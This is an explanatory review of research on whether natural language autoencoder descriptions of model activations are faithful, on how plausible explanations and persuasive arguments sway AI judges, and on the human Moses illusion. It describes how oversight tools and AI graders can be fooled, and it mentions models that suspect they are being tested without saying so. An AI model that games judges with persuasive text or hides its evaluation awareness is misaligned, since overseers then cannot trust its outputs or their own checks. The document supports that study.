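Part of the reason, as with similarity scores, is that reversing one word leaves the rest of the description unchanged. The unchanged words provide most of what the reconstructor needs, so the rebuilt activation hardly moves. In Denamganaï's tests, changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees.

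Even most of that small movement does not count as error. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees from the real one, and the edit moved it almost at right angles to this existing error. For angles of this size Pythagoras' theorem is a good approximation, and it gives a new error of

√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees.

The error therefore grows by only 0.06 degrees. It would grow by the full 1.6 degrees only if the false word moved the rebuilt activation directly away from the real one. That would be unusual, because these activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

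Dingeto reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, possibly the same one. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. That share is a lower bound because the test also missed much of the content known to be in the activations. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the gist of the description.

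Training can succeed even when almost all of the descriptions are implausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA with implausible claims. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. An AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal NLA's.

### How far the result reaches

The 60.2% figure is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and its 95% interval (47.1% to 72.8%) is compatible with no discrimination or a moderate amount. There may be a weak signal, because true descriptions did no better than chance (48.0% to 50.9%) against six kinds of mechanical word swap that did not deliberately falsify a claim. The gap between identification and discrimination is much more certain than the exact level of discrimination.

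The stand-in reader had advantages over a person because it had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each candidate with the real activation. But the cosine is a crude way to compare them, as it was for whole sentences. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output, and it was much better than the cosine at telling original descriptions from altered ones. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false rivals, so the rebuilt activations may contain a signal there that the cosine misses.

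A more serious problem is that the test assumes the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If a claim was already false, falsifying it only replaces one error with another, and there is no reason to expect the original description to score better. False originals, rather than the reconstructor's insensitivity to truth, could therefore explain some of the poor result.

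The study also covers only one NLA. Every falsified claim was about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have checked it without an NLA. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more for oversight, but the test gives no direct evidence about them.

A private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor seems an unlikely explanation. With such a code, the reconstructor would not work properly on text by another writer, but when an outside model paraphrased the descriptions, the typical change was only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a code. However, Dingeto did find such codes in small artificial settings, where the reconstruction depended on false words that only the paired reconstructor could decode.

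Lek and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared descriptions of very similar texts that imply different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An AI judge answered a question about one text using either that text's description or the other's. After a few hundred training steps, the judge typically gave the right answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability with the matching description as with the other one. Descriptions can therefore preserve differences that a summary of the topic would lose. But each text has its own activation, so this is still a test of identification, though a harder one. A person with a single description still can't tell which of its claims to believe.

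### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical version of this objection. They divide a description into a part that identifies a state and a part that characterizes what the state does. In their example, a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

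The editing experiments are the obvious test of this argument. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the description's claim about even numbers, and the model's behaviour changed to match, so characterizing words can affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such words raise the score when they move the rebuilt activation to the right place, whether or not they are true. The evidence about what the state did came from a separate test, which was observing the model's behaviour.

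Their reply is right about the score, and the formula for Δ suggests another reason for caution. Both terms in Δ come from text, so the real activation affects Δ only through the verbalizer's description. A made-up description with the same edit might produce a similar vector. The experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn a phrase about penalties into a vector with a fitting effect, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original phrase was true. Making the same edit to a made-up description would help to separate these two claims, but the published control was a random vector.

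The same gap affects one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. The evidence shows that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested.

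One proposed way to check characterizing claims is to edit them one at a time. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the original and edited reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

### Whether an influence changed the answer

When a prompt about the bond contains an expert's opinion, an overseer would want to know whether the opinion decided the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested two released NLAs on this kind of question. The models answered survey questions with and without an influence, such as a user's stated preference or a report of what most people had chosen. Sood then tested whether a simple classifier could recover three facts from the words in the NLA descriptions.

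The classifier recovered the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also recovered the direction of the influence well (0.81 or higher) in the cases Sood could measure. But it did little better than guessing (0.58 to 0.60) at detecting whether the influence had changed the answer. On another dataset this last figure was 0.83 to 0.92, but that set contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have benefited from their similar wording. The survey descriptions thus mentioned the answer and the influence but gave little indication of whether the influence had changed the answer.

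The activations did contain the relation. When the influence was a report of what most people chose, a probe on them reached 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the description. The probe's advantage was smaller on the other datasets. Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the influence had changed the answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training would have given the verbalizer little reward for including it.

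Bazzani and Mossing studied a similar question with the black-square prompts from earlier tests of self-reports. When Qwen3-8B got the final question wrong, an AI judge had to work out from the NLA description alone whether the square had caused the error. The judge's performance improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier words did not help.

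They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions, but Sood's probe suggests otherwise for at least some influences. The judge may also have missed clues. In Sood's study, an AI judge had to pick out the description from the run in which the influence had changed the answer. Even when a telltale word appeared in every such description and in none of the others, the judge was right only 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other.

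### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. After normal training, Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more steps with an AI judge that compared each description with the source text and the model's likely continuations. The judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized wrong ones. This factuality supervision substantially raised the share of accurate claims. The main drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

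An earlier attempt penalized false claims throughout training. The descriptions then made fewer false claims, but apparently because they had become vague. One source text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA penalized throughout training called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is accurate but gives little more than the theme. A verbalizer can avoid a penalty for false claims more easily by claiming less than by getting the details right.

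Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this down to east or west. The average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess and earns no reward. In their version, called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing that the answer is east or west now helps, so training rewards the description. Compared with ordinary NLAs they trained for the same models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported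 or contradicted.

Dingeto argues for training the model under study so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In a small language model, this training raised the share of content words that a new verbalizer stated correctly from 6% to about 45%. A separate probe could also check the verbalizer's claims, ranking true ones above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the training. The method protects only facts that developers choose in advance, and they have to build it into the model's training.

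When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it misread the activation or made a mistake while answering. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions from this reconstruction alone. A person can then check the reconstruction against the source. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of the method scored 0.624 on questions about gist and detail, against 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.492 for the strongest existing method. However, the final stage of training made its reconstructions more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word phrases were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

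These methods reward accuracy or information, but none requires the verbalizer's text to distinguish a true description from a similar false one. Denamganaï proposes adding that comparison to NLA training, but nobody has yet reported whether it works.

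## Plausibility: how explanations sway AI judges

Many of the studies so far used an AI judge to check an explanation or a claim. Developers do the same on a larger scale, to test models and to choose which answers training should reward. The judge often sees the explanation along with the answer, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could change the grade.

A typical judge is a language model prompted with a question, a candidate answer and a set of possible grades. If the prompt also contains a reference answer, the judge mostly has to compare two texts. Otherwise, it has to work out whether the answer is right. If the answer to the bond question is just "the price rises", the judge has to work out how a higher market rate affects the price. If the answer comes with the reversed explanation, the judge could instead check whether the explanation supports the answer, which it does.

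A model that gives a wrong answer can usually write a fluent argument for it, so a judge's rating of how convincing an explanation is measures plausibility, not truth.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JUPE, a benchmark for judges that can read images. Its 180 main questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges graded each answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" without seeing a reference answer, and the researchers counted the two "incorrect" grades as rejections.

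Only the explanation varied, while the image, question and answer stayed the same. GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds of supporting text: a plain justification added after the answer, a reasoning trace produced with the answer, and persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats and expert endorsement. The two controls were generic text and a reasoning trace from a different question in the same domain.

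The rejection rates below are averages over the 14 judges, and d' (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) follow from them:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | -0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | -0.84 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | -0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | -0.84 |
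| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | -0.39 |
| Borrowed reasoning trace | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

Without an explanation, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so

d' = z(0.767) - z(0.576) = 0.729 - 0.192 = 0.54

c = -(0.729 + 0.192) / 2 = -0.46.

With a plain justification, the acceptance rates were 87.4% and 70.3%, which gives

d' = 1.145 - 0.533 = 0.61

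c = -(1.145 + 0.533) / 2 = -0.84.

The judges became much more likely to accept answers of both kinds, while their ability to tell them apart hardly changed. Cai and colleagues got similar results when they calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them. With plain justifications, c fell by 0.39 on average (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50). On average, d' rose by 0.04, but the interval ran from -0.16 to +0.26, so discrimination could have become somewhat better or worse.

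Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and these ratings did not correlate with the techniques' effect on the judges. When the writer could see the image, threats, the most rhetorical technique, made judges reject wrong answers 15.2 percentage points less often, compared with 14.4 for packing in information, the least rhetorical.

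Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Supporting explanations led a judge to accept 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect". Some of these changes may be noise, for example from the random order of the grades, but generic text led judges to accept only 10% of such answers.

### Why accuracy hardly changed

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would barely notice this. With plain justifications, the average judge rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers. It also rejected about 9 fewer of the 84 correct ones, so its total number of correct verdicts fell by only about 3 out of 180. Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation.

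With a different mix of answers, accuracy could even rise. If 90% of the answers were correct and the rejection rates stayed the same, plain justifications would change accuracy by

0.9 × 10.7 - 0.1 × 12.7 = +8.4 percentage points,

even though the judge would accept just as large a share of the wrong answers.

The change would also distort an estimate of the answering model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini got 46.7% of the questions right. A developer who estimated its accuracy from the judges' overall acceptance rate would get 66.5% without explanations and 78.3% with plain justifications.

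### Generic and borrowed explanations

One of the two controls is a generic text that mentions careful examination, "key visual elements" and a coherent interpretation, but contains nothing specific about the image or the answer. It moved the judges slightly towards rejection, raising c by 0.08 on average, so the mere presence of explanation-like text doesn't explain the effect.

A borrowed reasoning trace uses the domain's vocabulary. In one example, a question about countries' GDP per capita is paired with a description of Tajikistan's line rising from about 1.0% to 1.5% on another chart. All 14 judges became more reluctant to accept answers with borrowed traces, and c, which measures this reluctance, rose by 0.95 on average. They rejected more than half of the correct answers.

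To persuade these judges, a text must therefore support the answer, not just use domain vocabulary. Cai and colleagues used an entailment model to estimate the probability that each text implied its answer. The average was 0.695 for plain justifications, 0.032 for borrowed traces and 0.002 for generic text. But stronger support didn't make an explanation more persuasive. Reasoning traces written for the answers had the lowest average of the supporting texts (0.489) but reduced rejection the most.

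This control doesn't show how judges would treat an explanation that discusses the right question but argues against the answer. A borrowed trace is about a different question, so it loses both its relevance and its support for the answer. JUPE also doesn't classify the errors in its explanations, so it can't show whether reversed relations are more or less persuasive than other errors, such as misread charts.

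### Arguments for and against the same answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) kept the topic fixed and changed the direction of the argument. They took 100 questions about everyday and social situations, each with one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

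In one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the correct answer is a bedroom. The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against it is that people in many households share bedrooms. Both arguments are about privacy, which is the right consideration, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

These are the average ratings for the half of the questions that came from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general knowledge:

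| Raters | Answer | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| People | wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| OpenAI models | correct | 4.30 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 3.76 |
| OpenAI models | wrong | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.48 | 2.49 |
| Other models | correct | 3.64 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Other models | wrong | 2.40 | 3.32 | 1.94 | 2.70 |

The models rated an answer higher with an argument for it than with an argument against it, whether the answer was correct or wrong. The OpenAI models gave wrong answers with a supporting argument an average rating of 3.27, well above the 2.56 they gave correct answers with an opposing argument. A developer who compared these two ratings would usually choose the wrong answer.

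Arguments also made it harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones by their ratings. Without an argument, the OpenAI models rated correct answers 2.06 points higher than wrong ones. Arguments in favour reduced this gap to 1.28 points, and arguments against reduced it to 1.08. The limits of the rating scale explain some of the change. Correct answers started at 4.30, so they had little room to rise, and wrong answers started at 2.24, so they had less room to fall than correct ones.

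A changed rating isn't always a mistake, because plausibility is a matter of degree and an argument can draw attention to a circumstance the rater had overlooked. But the arguments added no new facts about the situation in the question, and their length had almost no effect on the ratings. The OpenAI models might favour text by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. However, the other models' ratings also changed a lot, so this can't be the main reason for the changes.

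One difference in people's reactions was that an argument for a correct answer lowered their average rating from 4.35 to 3.91. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain.

### Weak and strong judges

The effect in JUPE varied widely between judges. With plain justifications, the eight open models rejected 25.0% of wrong answers on average, down from 46.1%. The average for the six proprietary models fell only from 37.4% to 35.9%. The rejection rate dropped by 4 to 8 percentage points for four of those six, but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

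Gemini 3.1 Pro responded very little to the content of the explanations. Its c rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with all three kinds of supporting text, and by 0.11 with generic text. It may have had an advantage, because its lowest reasoning setting allowed more reasoning than the settings used for the other proprietary judges. But reasoning doesn't fully protect judges from being swayed by explanations. When six open judges reasoned before grading on the four-grade scale, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when they graded immediately.

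GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Its rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5% for wrong answers and fell from 22.6% to 16.7% for correct ones, which raised d' from 0.17 to 0.67. Generic text alone raised its d' by 0.29, so some of the gain may have come from seeing any text at all. The improvement also didn't fully carry over to a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, where Luna rejected fewer answers, both correct and wrong, when it saw plain justifications.

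Knowing the right answer only partly protects a judge from persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves, but they rejected only 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 77% when given persuasive arguments.

Judges that work only with text show a similar divide. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade answers by Qwen3-8B, first alone and then with the model's reasoning. On 500 factual questions, Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% right. The published figures are shares of all answers, and converting them to acceptance rates gives:

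| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 50% | 84% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 96% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | 45% | 91% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 23% | 75% | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 29% | 91% | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 8% | 56% | 1.59 |

Claude's agreement with the true labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues conclude from this that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. But the rise came mostly from Claude rejecting more answers, both right and wrong, which can raise agreement because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. Its d', which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, did not improve.

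On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were correct, so accepting more answers tends to raise a judge's agreement. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also raised the number of wrong answers the model accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

Reasoning sometimes contains useful evidence. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, the correct year, and strong judges rejected the answer. But on a question about who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, the reasoning put the song on the wrong album and confidently named the wrong person, and weak judges accepted the answer. Even the strong judges were more willing to accept answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning.

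Judges also react to features unrelated to whether the answer is right. Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers and the rest of the reasoning were the same. Putting the same kind of statement at the end lowered the rate only to 39.2%.

Conversely, a judge can keep its verdict when a claim's meaning changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of purely stylistic edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A judge can therefore be very consistent without being accurate. The edits that changed meaning made claims broader or more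 certain, so the result doesn't show how often the judges would miss a reversed direction.

### Warnings and different questions

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the judging prompt. The averages below cover ten judges who saw persuasive arguments written with access to the image:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
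| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

None of the sentences restored the average rejection of wrong answers to its level without explanations. The most successful one, which asked for caution, mostly changed the threshold for rejecting an answer. It had its largest effect on Gemma 3-12B, whose rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct ones, while its d' stayed at 0.64. It slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection of wrong answers.

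*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for judges that checked documents using a supplied record. Gaps in the record made the judges miss faults they could find from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, some judges caught most or all of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms also returned.

Asking a more specific question can work better. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why a request had failed under fixed rules. In one case, a family couldn't get public housing because its assets were above the limit and it owned a suitable home. The explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family only reduced its assets, it would be refused again.

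Three text-only judges gave such explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness in 84% to 89% of cases. These ratings separated explanations that could lead to approval from the rest little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved. On this question, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92.

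The first question tested something different, since an explanation can give only true reasons and still leave out one that matters. But the large difference shows that a judge may be able to find a flaw that it doesn't report when asked a general question about correctness. The specific question also has a definite answer, which the judge can work out from the rules instead of from how good the explanation sounds. The judge still has to be capable, and Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Arunkumar V could tell which judges were reliable only because software had computed the right answers.

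## Why readers overlook an error that fits the topic

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson reported this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. Readers can miss the error in a reversed explanation for a similar reason, because everything in it fits the subject and only a word or two is wrong.

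Erickson and Mattson told people in advance that some questions might have no answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the relevant facts still fell for such questions 52.3% of the time. People did not fall for the question about the Ark when it named Nixon instead of Moses. Smaller differences in how closely the names are related also matter. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul in which people accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, and 16% when it was less related.

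The relation can be superficial. In another experiment on Büttner's list, by van Oostendorp and Kok, some people first learned to associate the wrong name with other concepts from the sentence. This raised the error rate from 17% to 32% for less related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people missed the error in questions about what Louis Armstrong said on the moon as often as they missed the one about Moses, although Louis shares little with Neil Armstrong except a surname and fame.

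### Four accounts of the illusion

Readers seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. If they did notice it, catching the error should be easier than answering the intended question, which requires the extra step of ignoring the error. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some people to ignore errors and others to catch them. By Büttner's figures, those who ignored errors answered correctly 75.6% of the time. Those who had to catch errors were slower, and were correct 61.7% of the time when the question contained few terms related to the answer and 42.1% when it contained many.

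Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this test has a weakness, because a habit of reading cooperatively might itself make errors easy to ignore. They therefore offered "can't say" as an option on every question, so that choosing it was a normal way to cooperate. Their 98 students still chose the tempting answer to 49% of the misleading questions. Some may not have known the facts, but in a second experiment, leaving out questions on which people failed a knowledge test lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%. Paying for correct answers reduced the illusion slightly.

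Reder and Kusbit showed people questions one word at a time and found that, if anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. This is evidence against the idea that readers miss the error because they skip the word or fail to take it in, since they should then spend less time on it.

Or readers may take in the word but recall too little of the story to see the conflict. If so, studying the correct fact beforehand should help them notice the error. Reder and Kusbit found that studying made answers faster and more often correct, but didn't reliably improve detection. People missed 31% of the errors after studying and 35% without it, and in a further experiment they missed 24% and 29%. Studying might therefore help detection a little, but missing knowledge can't explain most of the illusion.

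This left Reder and Kusbit with partial matching, the idea that a reader compares the question with a stored fact and accepts it if the two overlap enough. Moses can pass for Noah because both are bearded old men from the Bible whose stories involve water, but Nixon can't. Partial matching is usually sensible, since questions seldom repeat a fact in the words in which the reader learned it, and a reader who insisted on an exact match would understand very little. But Reder and Kusbit had reached this account by ruling out other explanations, and they might have missed one, so it also needed a direct test.

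### Catching more errors without telling them apart

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) ran such a test in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. They also asked whether earlier attempts to reduce the illusion had made people better at telling misleading questions from sound ones, or only more inclined to object. They mixed misleading questions with sound ones, such as the Moses question asked about Noah instead. Students had to answer the sound questions and say "can't say" to the misleading ones.

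The researchers tried four ways to help students notice the error. In one, students studied the facts beforehand with either the key word (NOAH) or the answer (TWO) in capitals. In another, they only had to look for errors, not answer the questions. In two versions of a third experiment, the questions themselves had the key word in capitals. In the last experiment, a separate question just before the misleading one drew attention to a detail that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted.

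| Condition | "Can't say" to misleading questions | "Can't say" to sound questions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied with answer in capitals | 63% | 3% | 2.88 |
| Studied with key word in capitals | 75% | 4% | 3.11 |
| Answered and looked for errors | 40% | 5% | 1.70 |
| Only looked for errors | 62% | 11% | 1.62 |
| Question in ordinary type | 48% | 4% | 2.34 |
| Key word in capitals | 62% | 9% | 2.23 |
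| Question in ordinary type (repeat) | 53% | 4% | 2.43 |
| Key word in capitals (repeat) | 66% | 6% | 2.54 |
| After an unrelated question | 47% | 4% | 2.46 |
| After a distinguishing question | 59% | 3% | 2.95 |

Every kind of help led students to catch more errors, but the first three also led them to object more often to sound questions, and d' barely changed. A researcher who had used only misleading questions would have judged every kind of help successful.

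The acceptance threshold did change. If every reply except "can't say" counts as accepting the question, students in the first experiment with capitals in the question accepted 96% of sound questions and 52% of misleading ones in ordinary type. With the key word in capitals, they accepted 91% and 38%. The thresholds, calculated from these average rates, are

c = -(1.75 + 0.05) / 2 = -0.90

c = -(1.34 - 0.31) / 2 = -0.52.

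The capitals made students less ready to accept a question of either kind. Explanations moved AI judges' thresholds in the opposite direction.

The paper's subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity", slightly overstates its findings. Kamas and colleagues also measured discrimination with A', which doesn't assume normal curves. By that measure, capitals in the question improved discrimination a little, from 0.791 to 0.831, and from 0.831 to 0.864 in the repeat. The experiments also had only 27 to 52 students each. Kamas and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 500 to confirm differences in d' as small as those in the first three experiments, but they argued that such small gains would mean little and be of little use to theory.

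The exception is a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as the parted sea. It improved discrimination without significantly changing the threshold, although the gain was significant only in A' and narrowly missed significance in d'. A question about something they have in common, such as which religions study their stories, had no such benefit. Partial matching predicts this difference if readers compare features of a word, not whole words. Putting Moses's name in capitals makes all his features more prominent, including those he shares with Noah, while a question about the parted sea emphasizes a feature that doesn't fit the Ark.

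Telling readers to be careful, or even pointing to the word that might be wrong, may mostly make them reject more explanations overall. To help them catch reversed explanations, it could be more useful to remind them of what separates the right claim from the wrong one. For the bond, that might mean asking readers, before they see the explanation, what a buyer could earn elsewhere. The experiments didn't test anything this complex.

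Overlooking an error can also affect what people say later. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had read the misleading version of a question gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time when later asked for the correct name. The rate was 2.7% after the correct version and 3.3% after a version with no name.

### Do readers half notice?

People who miss the error may still sense that something is off. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked people to answer under time pressure while doing a memory task, then let them reconsider. Even in their first answers, people who fell for a misleading question were less confident than people answering sound ones. Some people caught the error immediately, so avoiding the illusion doesn't always require slow thought.

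Recordings of brain activity give less support to the idea that readers unconsciously detect the errors they miss. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* used harder examples, such as where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and found no sign of unconscious detection. The thesis *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* found some signs of it in brain recordings or eye movements, but describes them as weak and in need of replication. Lower confidence and a brain response are different measures, so both results could be right. But a reader couldn't use a small average drop in confidence to work out which word to check.

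### Making the text harder to read

If readers accept a question because it feels familiar, making it feel less familiar should help them catch errors. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this by printing questions in clear black type or a grey script font. Each person answered a misleading question and a sound one, which was about the country famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, with 32 students, the misleading question was about Moses. In the second, with 60, it was about what swallowed Joshua (it should have been Jonah).

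| Experiment and font | Fell for the misleading question | Caught the error | Answered the sound question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, easy font | 15 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Moses, hard font | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Joshua, easy font | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Joshua, hard font | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Across the two experiments, the hard-to-read font lowered the share of people who gave the tempting wrong answer from 62% to 33%, but it also lowered the share who correctly named Switzerland from 72% to 51%. Song and Schwarz conclude that the font made people trust their first answer less, which prevents errors when that answer is wrong but causes them when it is right. Closer attention alone would not explain why fewer people correctly answered the question that contained no error.

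This resembles the threshold shift that Kamas and colleagues found, but nobody in the Moses experiment called the Switzerland question misleading. Those who got it wrong said they didn't know or named another country. With only one sound question per person, the experiments can't show whether people's ability to tell sound questions from misleading ones changed. The drop in correct answers to the Switzerland question was also not significant in the second experiment alone. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled many attempts to improve people's answers to tricky mathematics problems by using hard-to-read fonts and found no benefit.

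### Details that make a bad explanation more acceptable

The question about burying survivors comes from Barton and Sanford (1993). Spotting the error doesn't depend on remembering a story, since anyone who thinks about the word "survivors" can see it. Yet in Büttner's summary, only 26% to 46% of people noticed it when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle accident. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so a question about burial seems to fit. When Barton and Sanford added information relevant to where the burial should take place, detection fell from 76% to 49%, while irrelevant information had no such effect. Including many relevant details in an explanation may therefore make an error in it harder to see.

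Irrelevant information can itself influence readers if it sounds scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones merely restated it. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain areas, which added nothing to the argument.

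The readers were people without training in neuroscience, students taking a neuroscience course, and experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But the first two groups found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant information about the brain, especially when the explanations were bad. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when this information was added. The students showed the effect despite taking a course, so readers may need more than familiarity with a subject's vocabulary to notice when it adds nothing to an explanation.

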